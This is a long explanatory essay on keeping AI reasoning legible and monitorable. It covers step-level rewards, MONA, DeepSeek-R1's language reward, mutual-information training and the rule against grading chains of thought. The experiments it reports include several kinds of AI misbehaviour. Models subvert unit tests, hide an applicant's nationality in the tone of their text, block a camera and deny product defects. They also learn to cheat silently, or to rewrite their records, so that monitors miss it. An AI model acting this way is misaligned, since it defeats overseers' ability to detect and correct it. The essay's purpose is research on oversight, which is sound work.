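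OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but not what was rewarded. It also mentions a learned scoring function that chose among finished answers. On one competition, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when the scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI didn't reveal whether this function scored steps or whole solutions.

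Two members of the o1 team later gave hints about how it was trained. Hunter Lightman, lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled when a model trained with the new method beat "any of our bespoke systems". In OpenAI's online talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo explained that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little for a model to imitate. The solution was to let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Neither account rules out step rewards, but both suggest that OpenAI's progress came from giving the model more freedom in how it reasoned.

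### MONA

Step rewards have another weakness that even a much better judge would not fix. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for a whole task, so an early step also gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. A model can therefore learn to write a step that looks fine to the judge but secretly sets up a high reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that credit. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the Google DeepMind team behind it changed what each step tries to maximize:

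ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

An overseer, either a person or a model, gives approval by predicting how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

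The team compared the two methods in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivially easy tests that poor code could pass, so it scored well in training and badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but higher on the good tests. The team had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, so it is hard to infer how large the effect would be in normal training.

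The second setting matters more for readable agents. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The tone of the rewritten text conveyed the nationality instead. The model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances with more doubt when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

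This is a small version of what Stuhlmüller and Byun had feared would happen if developers trained readable steps together for the final result. The steps passed each other only plain English, but the English had become a code. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused this. The credit passed back from the final decision was enough, since the model still hid nationality in one run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

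In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in and earned two points. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the team added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the MONA agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but planning further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera.

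Using real results to improve the forecasts brings the problem back. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from the rewritten text. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the copy.

Almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less of the measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs. The team recommended against using MONA on the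 systems of early 2025, since the harm those systems could do was limited and ordinary monitoring would probably catch it. Companies with strong rivals had little reason to use MONA when its own designers advised against it.

### Where step rewards stand in late 2026

Researchers are still working on process reward models. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) cites work on them from two major 2026 conferences. More papers appeared in November, including *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). GRPO is the group comparison that DeepSeek used. But the labels have changed in a way that affects legibility.

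Human labels were too expensive, so researchers automated the labeling. One common method is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. For agents that use tools, it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A high score used to mean that a person would agree with the step, but under these methods it means that the step tends to lead to success, whether or not anyone can follow it. This can make training more efficient, but it gives the model no particular reason to stay understandable, which is why MONA rules out such labels.

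Researchers also haven't solved the problem of models exploiting step scores. According to *VeriGate* (2026), these scores help a model learn which parts of a solution mattered, but models trained directly on them as their main reward exploit the reward model's quirks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the reward model with a program that checks whether each step has the required form. The program is much harder to fool, but it works only for steps written in a structured way, and most reasoning in English isn't.

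Some step checkers are now useful outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) describes one for biology lab protocols that catches about 70% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 1.6% of sound ones. It does far better than VersaPRM, a more general process reward model, which suggests that checkers may need training for each field. The biology checker would help scientists review protocols, but using it as a reward would be risky, because a model in training could learn to make the roughly 30% of mistakes that the checker misses.

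Two related methods don't require splitting the reasoning into steps. In *rubric grading*, a model scores a whole response against a written list of criteria. In *self-verification*, a model checks its own work, and training can reward it for checking accurately. Developers need such methods when there is no answer key. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. A rubric could include criteria for sound reasoning, but the grader is still a learned model that another model can exploit. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can also make it misleading. Companies keep much of their training private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the strongest models of late 2026 rely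 on step scores, rubrics or self-verification.

### Could more research have made it win?

Process supervision lost its lead in mathematics and code because developers had a cheaper reward that was harder to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that process reward models are unnecessary wherever a program can check the answer. Lack of money explains less here than it might for Ought. OpenAI had one of the best models in the world, paid for 800,000 labels and kept some of the same researchers working on the problem. DeepSeek also tried the method.

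To compete there, researchers would have needed a judge that stays accurate while an increasingly strong model trains against it. That is much harder than building one that ranks finished solutions well, and the warning in *VeriGate* suggests they still lacked one in 2026. More work before 2024 might have produced labels that allow for backtracking and better ways to combine step scores with answer checks. It would probably have made step scoring a stronger supplement to outcome rewards without replacing them. Process feedback had better prospects on questions with no answer key, where Uesato and colleagues had originally recommended it, but developers built their reasoning models on mathematics and code.

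Even if process reward models had outperformed the alternatives, they would not have been enough to make an agent legible. As Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned, a model can write valid steps that don't reflect how it reached its answer. MONA does more for legibility because it removes one incentive to hide information in the text, but a company using it would have to accept lower measured performance.

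## Training models to write readable reasoning: DeepSeek-R1 and later objectives

Developers can also keep the reasoning readable by changing other parts of training while still rewarding final answers. DeepSeek had a practical reason to try this, since R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of the base model's training text. R1-Zero's reward did not discourage either problem.

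### A reward for keeping to one language

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then used reinforcement learning again and, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains, added a *language-consistency reward*:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If correctness earns 1 and the target language is English, a right answer with reasoning that is 80% English earns 1.8 in total, and one with reasoning entirely in English earns 2. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 1, as much as a right answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese. The language reward measures only the share of words that are in English, so nonsense written in English would earn all of it.

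DeepSeek also had an intermediate version of R1 write solutions, then discarded wrong answers and any reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It used the roughly 600,000 solutions that remained to train the next version.

To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 with and without it. The reward kept language mixing under control, whereas without it the mixing increased as training went on. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. Although it had strong rivals, DeepSeek accepted this small loss, mainly because users prefer text they can read.

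R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many, and DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at that size. The closest evidence is the scores for each stage of training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Finished R1 |
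|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

The finished R1 was much better at programming than R1-Zero but worse on the olympiad and the science questions. Readability may explain some of that loss, but the models differed in many other ways, since R1 was also trained in general skills such as writing. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop after the first stage to too few readable examples.

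### What a single language costs

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of language more cleanly. They gave 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers, averaging about seven switches per problem. When they blocked English tokens so that it could reason only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

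Some of the language switches had an obvious use. The English word "undefined", for a division by zero, is a single token with a precise meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal states whether a switch would help, and used its predictions to force or block switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, so the model's own switching could be improved.

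The 5.6-point loss probably overstates what a developer would give up. Li and colleagues imposed the restriction on a finished model, which had no chance to learn to reason well without English. They acknowledged that such a hard restriction might reduce performance by itself.

They also tested DeepSeek's models and found, unexpectedly, that R1 switched languages in 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero in only 10.9%. They suspected this happened because they always took the most likely next token when generating answers. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language, 0.38% compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek's language reward was based on a similar measure. A model can get a higher language reward by making its switches shorter, even if it switches more often.

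*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to push a model's reasoning back towards whichever language dominated its original training text. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that became more accurate without its language reward but answered every question in English. Drift towards English is a problem for users who need to check reasoning in another language, though not for a safety team that reads English.

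A language reward makes reasoning easier to read but not more faithful. In the MONA experiment, the model that conveyed applicants' nationality through its tone wrote ordinary English, so it would have earned the full language reward.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In July 2024, two months before it released o1, OpenAI published a method for training models to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. So they trained a large "prover" model to write solutions alongside a much smaller "verifier" model that learned to judge whether they were correct.

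The prover earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. These had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to recognize plausible mistakes from the sneaky solutions, so over several rounds the helpful prover had to write solutions clear enough for the verifier, a weak model, to tell them apart from convincing wrong ones.

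Time-limited human judges also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for right answers. DeepSeek could accept a slight loss in coding performance, but a company competing on mathematics scores could hardly accept a loss this large.

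The method also needs an answer key, and it only makes correct work easier to recognize. The verifier evaluates the written solution and cannot detect whether the prover relied on the steps in it.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. Ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to help the model earn a high reward, but text that does this may be a poor guide for a monitor trying to predict what the model will do.

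Developers can reward a model whenever a monitor predicts its behaviour correctly. But an earlier attempt at this produced only limited and inconsistent gains, and developers can't label kinds of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. Anwar and colleagues instead used the *mutual information* between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much knowing the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known.

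The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The program then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the chains:

reward = log (probability of the output after its own chain of thought ÷ average probability of that output after all the chains in the group)

For long outputs, the program also divides the result by the output's length. Suppose a customer asks whether a product has a known defect, and the model writes four chains of thought. One leads to the answer "no", which has a probability of 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If all four chains are so vague that "no" has a probability of 0.5 after each, the reward is log 1, which is 0.

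This calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label outputs as good or bad. It doesn't use a monitor either, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

However, a high reward doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text. If a model wrote "I will solve this properly" before all its cheating code and "I will cheat" before all its honest code, its reasoning would predict its output perfectly but mislead anyone who read it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had already shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (February 2026) that mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

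They therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. If "I will cheat" led to cheating code before this training, it should still do so afterwards. The reward adjusts only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty adjusts only how it writes its output. Because the penalty preserves the meaning the reasoning had before training, the method works best on a model that still reasons in ordinary language. They also capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training focuses on the vaguer ones.

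### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues first applied the method to three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative.

Compression did the mildest damage, and companies have a reason to use it because shorter reasoning is cheaper. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to reason more briefly. On GPQA Diamond, its median reasoning shrank from 881 tokens to 261. A second model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training raised the rating to 3.66, recovering just over half the loss, while the reasoning grew only to 384 tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered about a quarter of the loss in rating. Compression had also reduced AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the new training raised it to 64.2%.

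The next model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to pass the visible tests in programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. On new problems, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of this cheating.

| | Before the new training | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
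| Correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the model solved far more problems honestly. The monitor raised few false alarms but still missed most of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues then gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original cheating model and had it write the code. The cheating model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2%. This is good evidence that the reasoning text influenced the code.

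In the last test, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent for a fictional company. Training on invented documents had taught it to hide product defects. It was then trained on more documents, which described a monitor that looked for signs of concealment and a threat to shut the model down. Before the new training, the model denied known defects 55.6% of the time, usually reasoning that no public notice existed and so the answer was "no". A monitor recognized 39.5% of these denials as deceptive. After the new training, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor recognized 93.1% of those denials as deceptive.

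The repair was incomplete, since the model had denied defects less than 1% of the time before the damage. The rate of denials also varied a lot between training runs. Without the penalty, the denials disappeared. Restricting how much a model can change makes its reasoning less likely to become a private code, but it can also preserve bad behaviour.

### Results on undamaged models

Companies would mostly want to use the method on models with nothing obviously wrong with their reasoning, but the improvement was tiny for GPT-OSS-120B without compression.

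| Test | Rating of the reasoning (0 to 4) | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 → 3.84 | 881 → 1,269 | 50.4% → 49.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 → 3.97 | 258 → 347 | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3.87 → 3.88 | 2,646 → 3,331 | 77.9% → 80.8% |

The ratings were already close to the maximum, so this test could not have shown a large gain. Accuracy hardly changed, and with only 60 problems, the rise on AIME could be due to chance. Making the reasoning more legible also made it 26% to 44% longer, and a company pays to compute those extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

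A 7-billion-parameter version of R1 improved more clearly. Anwar and colleagues gave it harmful requests, and monitors read part of its reasoning to predict whether it would respond safely. The better monitor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on a set of requests called HarmBench, where guessing would get 50%, and by about five points on each of two other sets. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses on two of the three sets and slightly more on the third.

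These results show that the text became more predictive, but not necessarily more faithful. The reward compares what the model would do after different chains of thought, so a high reward means that the output depends on the text. But a chain of thought that stated the answer without giving reasons would also earn a high reward. In the customer-support examples that Anwar and colleagues published, the repaired model's reasoning nearly always ends with the words "Final answer".

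The team ran one test of whether the reasoning before the answer mattered more after training. They restarted the model from different points in its reasoning and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For a 20-billion-parameter model making ethical judgements, the share of responses with at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt nudged it towards one answer. But both increases were uncertain enough to be consistent with no improvement, and the reasoning had roughly doubled in length. The team chose to report an early version of the model because further training made the reasoning much longer still. So there is only weak evidence that the method makes the reasoning more important in an undamaged model.

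In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia suggested limiting hidden computation directly, by teaching a model to stop its internal processing early on words that are easy to predict. This would leave less room for unwritten reasoning. They expected the change to make the model easier to monitor and were looking for collaborators to continue the work.

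### When ordinary training improves monitorability

Training on outcomes sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, and in those cases a special objective matters less. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where a program can check requirements such as a word limit. They rewarded the models for correct answers and formatting, but not for being easy to monitor.

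Xiong and colleagues tested monitorability mostly by planting hints in the questions. The score multiplies the share of changed answers the monitor catches by the share of unchanged answers it clears. A monitor that gets 80% right in both groups scores 0.64, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The average score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. The gains were smaller over the next 500 steps, and training on mathematics alone reduced the score by 0.04. Instruction following helped the most. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.54 when trained on everything else, and 0.64 when Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction following. The smaller model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.57.

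Companies could easily adopt this measure, because customers want models that follow instructions and developers already train for it. But the instruction-following data has to be mixed with other training data, because training the smaller model on instruction following alone substantially reduced its overall ability.

It is less clear that the reasoning became more faithful. Xiong and colleagues looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Models got higher monitoring scores when their answers drew more on the prompt, and lower scores when they drew more on the reasoning. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model could score better by attending more closely to it, even if its answers didn't depend more on its reasoning. They warned of a "false sense of monitorability". They also replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether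 the final answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring scores for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

Companies train their strongest models under conditions similar to those that reduced monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics and allowed it 8,192 tokens per response instead of 4,096, its average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although it became slightly better at the tasks. The score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones, probably because the model found too few right answers to the hard problems to learn from. A more capable model might find enough, but developers shouldn't count on monitorability improving without being trained for when they train on long solutions to hard problems.

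### Could these methods have worked at the frontier?

Of these methods, only the language reward is publicly known to have been used in a model that competed with the best of its time. The largest model in Anwar and colleagues' experiments was GPT-OSS-120B, and they trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model. They left open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, and whether the method would help with failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. Whether the gains last matters especially to a company that keeps improving its models with outcome rewards, because each new round could weaken the link again.

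Researchers could have started answering these questions sooner. The mutual-information reward reuses the groups of solutions that DeepSeek's training method already generates and needs no human labels, so a well-funded laboratory could have tried it at scale soon after R1 appeared in January 2025. Longer reasoning would have added real expense, but that would have been much easier to accept than losing half the improvement in accuracy.

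## OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought

DeepSeek's language reward and the mutual-information reward both shape the text that a model writes as it reasons. Under OpenAI's rule, the reward depends only on the model's answers and actions, not on its chain of thought. OpenAI already followed this rule when it announced o1 in September 2024. It wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it could not also train the reasoning to comply with company policy or to please users.

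A chatbot's ordinary replies are poor evidence of its intentions, because training penalizes it for writing anything objectionable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect ungraded reasoning to be better evidence. The model learns that it can write anything in its chain of thought without a penalty. Training also favours whatever reasoning leads to rewarded answers, so the text should contain reasoning that the model uses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the text to a network's internal numbers. Training adjusts both only for their usefulness, so both may contain an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

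According to this argument, the rule removes one motive for concealment. That doesn't show that the model writes down everything that matters, and a model that can do a task without written working may not mention the task at all.

### Penalizing "bad thoughts"

The main evidence for the rule comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which describes work by Bowen Baker and five colleagues. They were training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The model received a partly finished code repository and had to make it pass all of its unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code. It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing a file. Sometimes it subverted the tests instead of writing working code, an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high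 reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to watch for this. One version of the monitor saw only the agent's actions, while another also saw its reasoning and caught far more. The agent often stated its plans outright, writing things like "Let's hack". The team expected the gap between the monitors to widen as agents take on longer tasks, because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone.

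During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of the environments, and the team had to patch each one by hand. A company has its own reason to want a monitor that catches such hacks, because missing one means spending its computing budget on teaching a model to cheat.

The team then reduced the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning as suspicious. In this experiment, the monitor saw only the reasoning. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor detected almost none of that cheating.

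Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time.

| What the agent does | Expected reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A large enough penalty on the text makes open cheating worse than honesty, but it doesn't change the reward for silent cheating (the bottom row). Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries sometimes, so training will push the agent towards honest work in some cases and silent cheating in others. This fits the mixed result OpenAI reported.

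Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, because they judged that a small gain in ability might not be worth losing the monitor. Light pressure produced more capable and better-behaved models in their experiments, but they still urged extreme caution because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

Anwar and colleagues saw the same thing in a much smaller model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a deliberate flaw in the grading, and rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the flaw. Adding their mutual-information reward reduced this behavior.

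In a test by Anthropic, a model was much better at hiding reward hacking from a monitor when it got feedback from that monitor. For its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, Anthropic asked the model to rewrite records of reward hacking so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try again for up to ten rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considered the longer test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. Its confidence in the monitor therefore depends on keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward.

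### The reversal since 2023

Two years earlier, OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* had recommended judging a model's reasoning, a method called process supervision, partly on safety grounds. Lightman wrote it with colleagues including Baker, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. In July 2025, a paper by Korbak and colleagues, with Baker as a senior author, warned that process supervision might make a chain of thought less faithful and cited *Let's Verify Step by Step* as an example of the method. Schulman and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, endorsed the 2025 paper.

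The two positions are more compatible than they look, because the judges were assessing different things. In 2023 the labellers judged whether each step was correct and reasonable, which anyone who knows the mathematics can check from the solution. A model can satisfy an accurate judge of correctness only by writing correct steps. Baker's monitor checked whether the text revealed an intention to cheat. It had no other evidence, so a model could satisfy it by changing the text and still cheat.

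The text was also different. In 2023 the model wrote a line-by-line solution for the user to read, whereas a reasoning model writes pages of working and then a separate answer. A developer who wants checkable mathematics can ask for a step-by-step solution in the answer, grade every line of it, and leave the working ungraded. This provides most of what Lightman and colleagues offered without breaking the 2025 rule.

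The conflict arises when a developer grades the chain of thought. A grader that checks the reasoning for correctness penalizes false starts, so the model would learn to write a tidy derivation whether or not it had found the answer that way.

Korbak and colleagues allowed for exceptions to the rule. They thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision could greatly improve how models behave. They suggested that in that case a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

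Taken literally, the rule would also forbid some of the training that keeps reasoning readable. DeepSeek's language reward and the mutual-information reward both score the chain of thought directly. Still, Anwar and colleagues present their method as an extension of the practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure. This seems right, because the danger in OpenAI's experiment came from rewarding reasoning for looking innocent, whereas Anwar and colleagues' method rewards it for being informative about what the model does next. A sensible version of the rule would forbid the first kind of reward and allow careful trials of the second, but it would be harder to state and to check than a ban on all grading.

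### How Anthropic broke the rule by accident

A large training run combines many environments, each with its own code for calculating the reward. If that code, or a grading model it calls, receives the whole transcript instead of just the answer, the reasoning can affect the reward without anyone intending it.

Anthropic (2025) revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and its tests, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. But *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes lapses in this practice. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4 to grading, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated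 near the end of training.

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had been able to see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also gone unnoticed during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to readers' comments on Redwood's post, it also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8.

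One of those readers argued that the error was harmless, because a grader that checks whether an office task was completed does not need the model's reasoning. Others replied that grading models often work from a list of desired behaviours and would mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report supports the reply, because it mentions some preference models among the graders that saw the reasoning. These models are trained to score how good a response is, so the content of the reasoning could easily affect their scores.

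Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so the error may have had nothing to do with it. One reader compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and found no significant difference in success on SHADE-Arena or a set of monitorability tests, despite the large drop in exposure. This is only mild evidence that the error did little harm, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

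### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic. It had built a system to detect automatically when a grader can see the chain of thought, run it on past training runs, and found cases in several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of *trajectories*, the records of single attempts at a task.

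OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done substantial damage. It found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also applied its monitorability tests from December 2025 and found that scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

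In further experiments, OpenAI graded chains of thought on purpose to see how much training it takes to change them, for instance to make them sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added information Redwood had asked for. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news had caused. The remaining worry concerns things that a model writes very rarely. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be 15 in every million trajectories overall, too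 few to show up when OpenAI compared its graders. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same.

Small percentages can still amount to a lot of training. Redwood Research guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens in total. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score 1% of the time, and 1% of 1.5% of ten trillion is 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this could plausibly be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

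Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of power-seeking or similar problems. Even if they had, it expected their reasoning to reveal most attempts to do something harmful, because the models would still need to think those attempts through. But the suppression would hide early evidence that something was wrong with the models' aims. This matters for later models too, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones.

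The review also shows that outsiders have to take much on trust. OpenAI staff told Redwood that the scenario about power-seeking was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood found the post reasonable if it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, and "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed the company had picked its evidence to reassure readers.

### What the rule costs

A model that is never penalized for its chain of thought may write things in it that a company would not want to publish, so OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize or clean up the text before anyone outside the company sees it. Users would then not see the original reasoning. Companies could show the raw text, but Korbak and colleagues feared that this would create pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, for legal reasons or to protect the company's reputation. They did not recommend for or against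 showing it.

This is a serious loss for a legible agent. Anyone could open the files of a Smallville character, but under OpenAI's rule the full text is mainly for the developer. A customer who must defend a decision to a regulator gets a summary by a model that did not make the decision. Hiding the text also hinders outside research. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own models with that of others, it chose models that give access to their full reasoning, and included only three. Companies may not see hiding the text as a drawback, however, because it keeps rivals from training on the reasoning.

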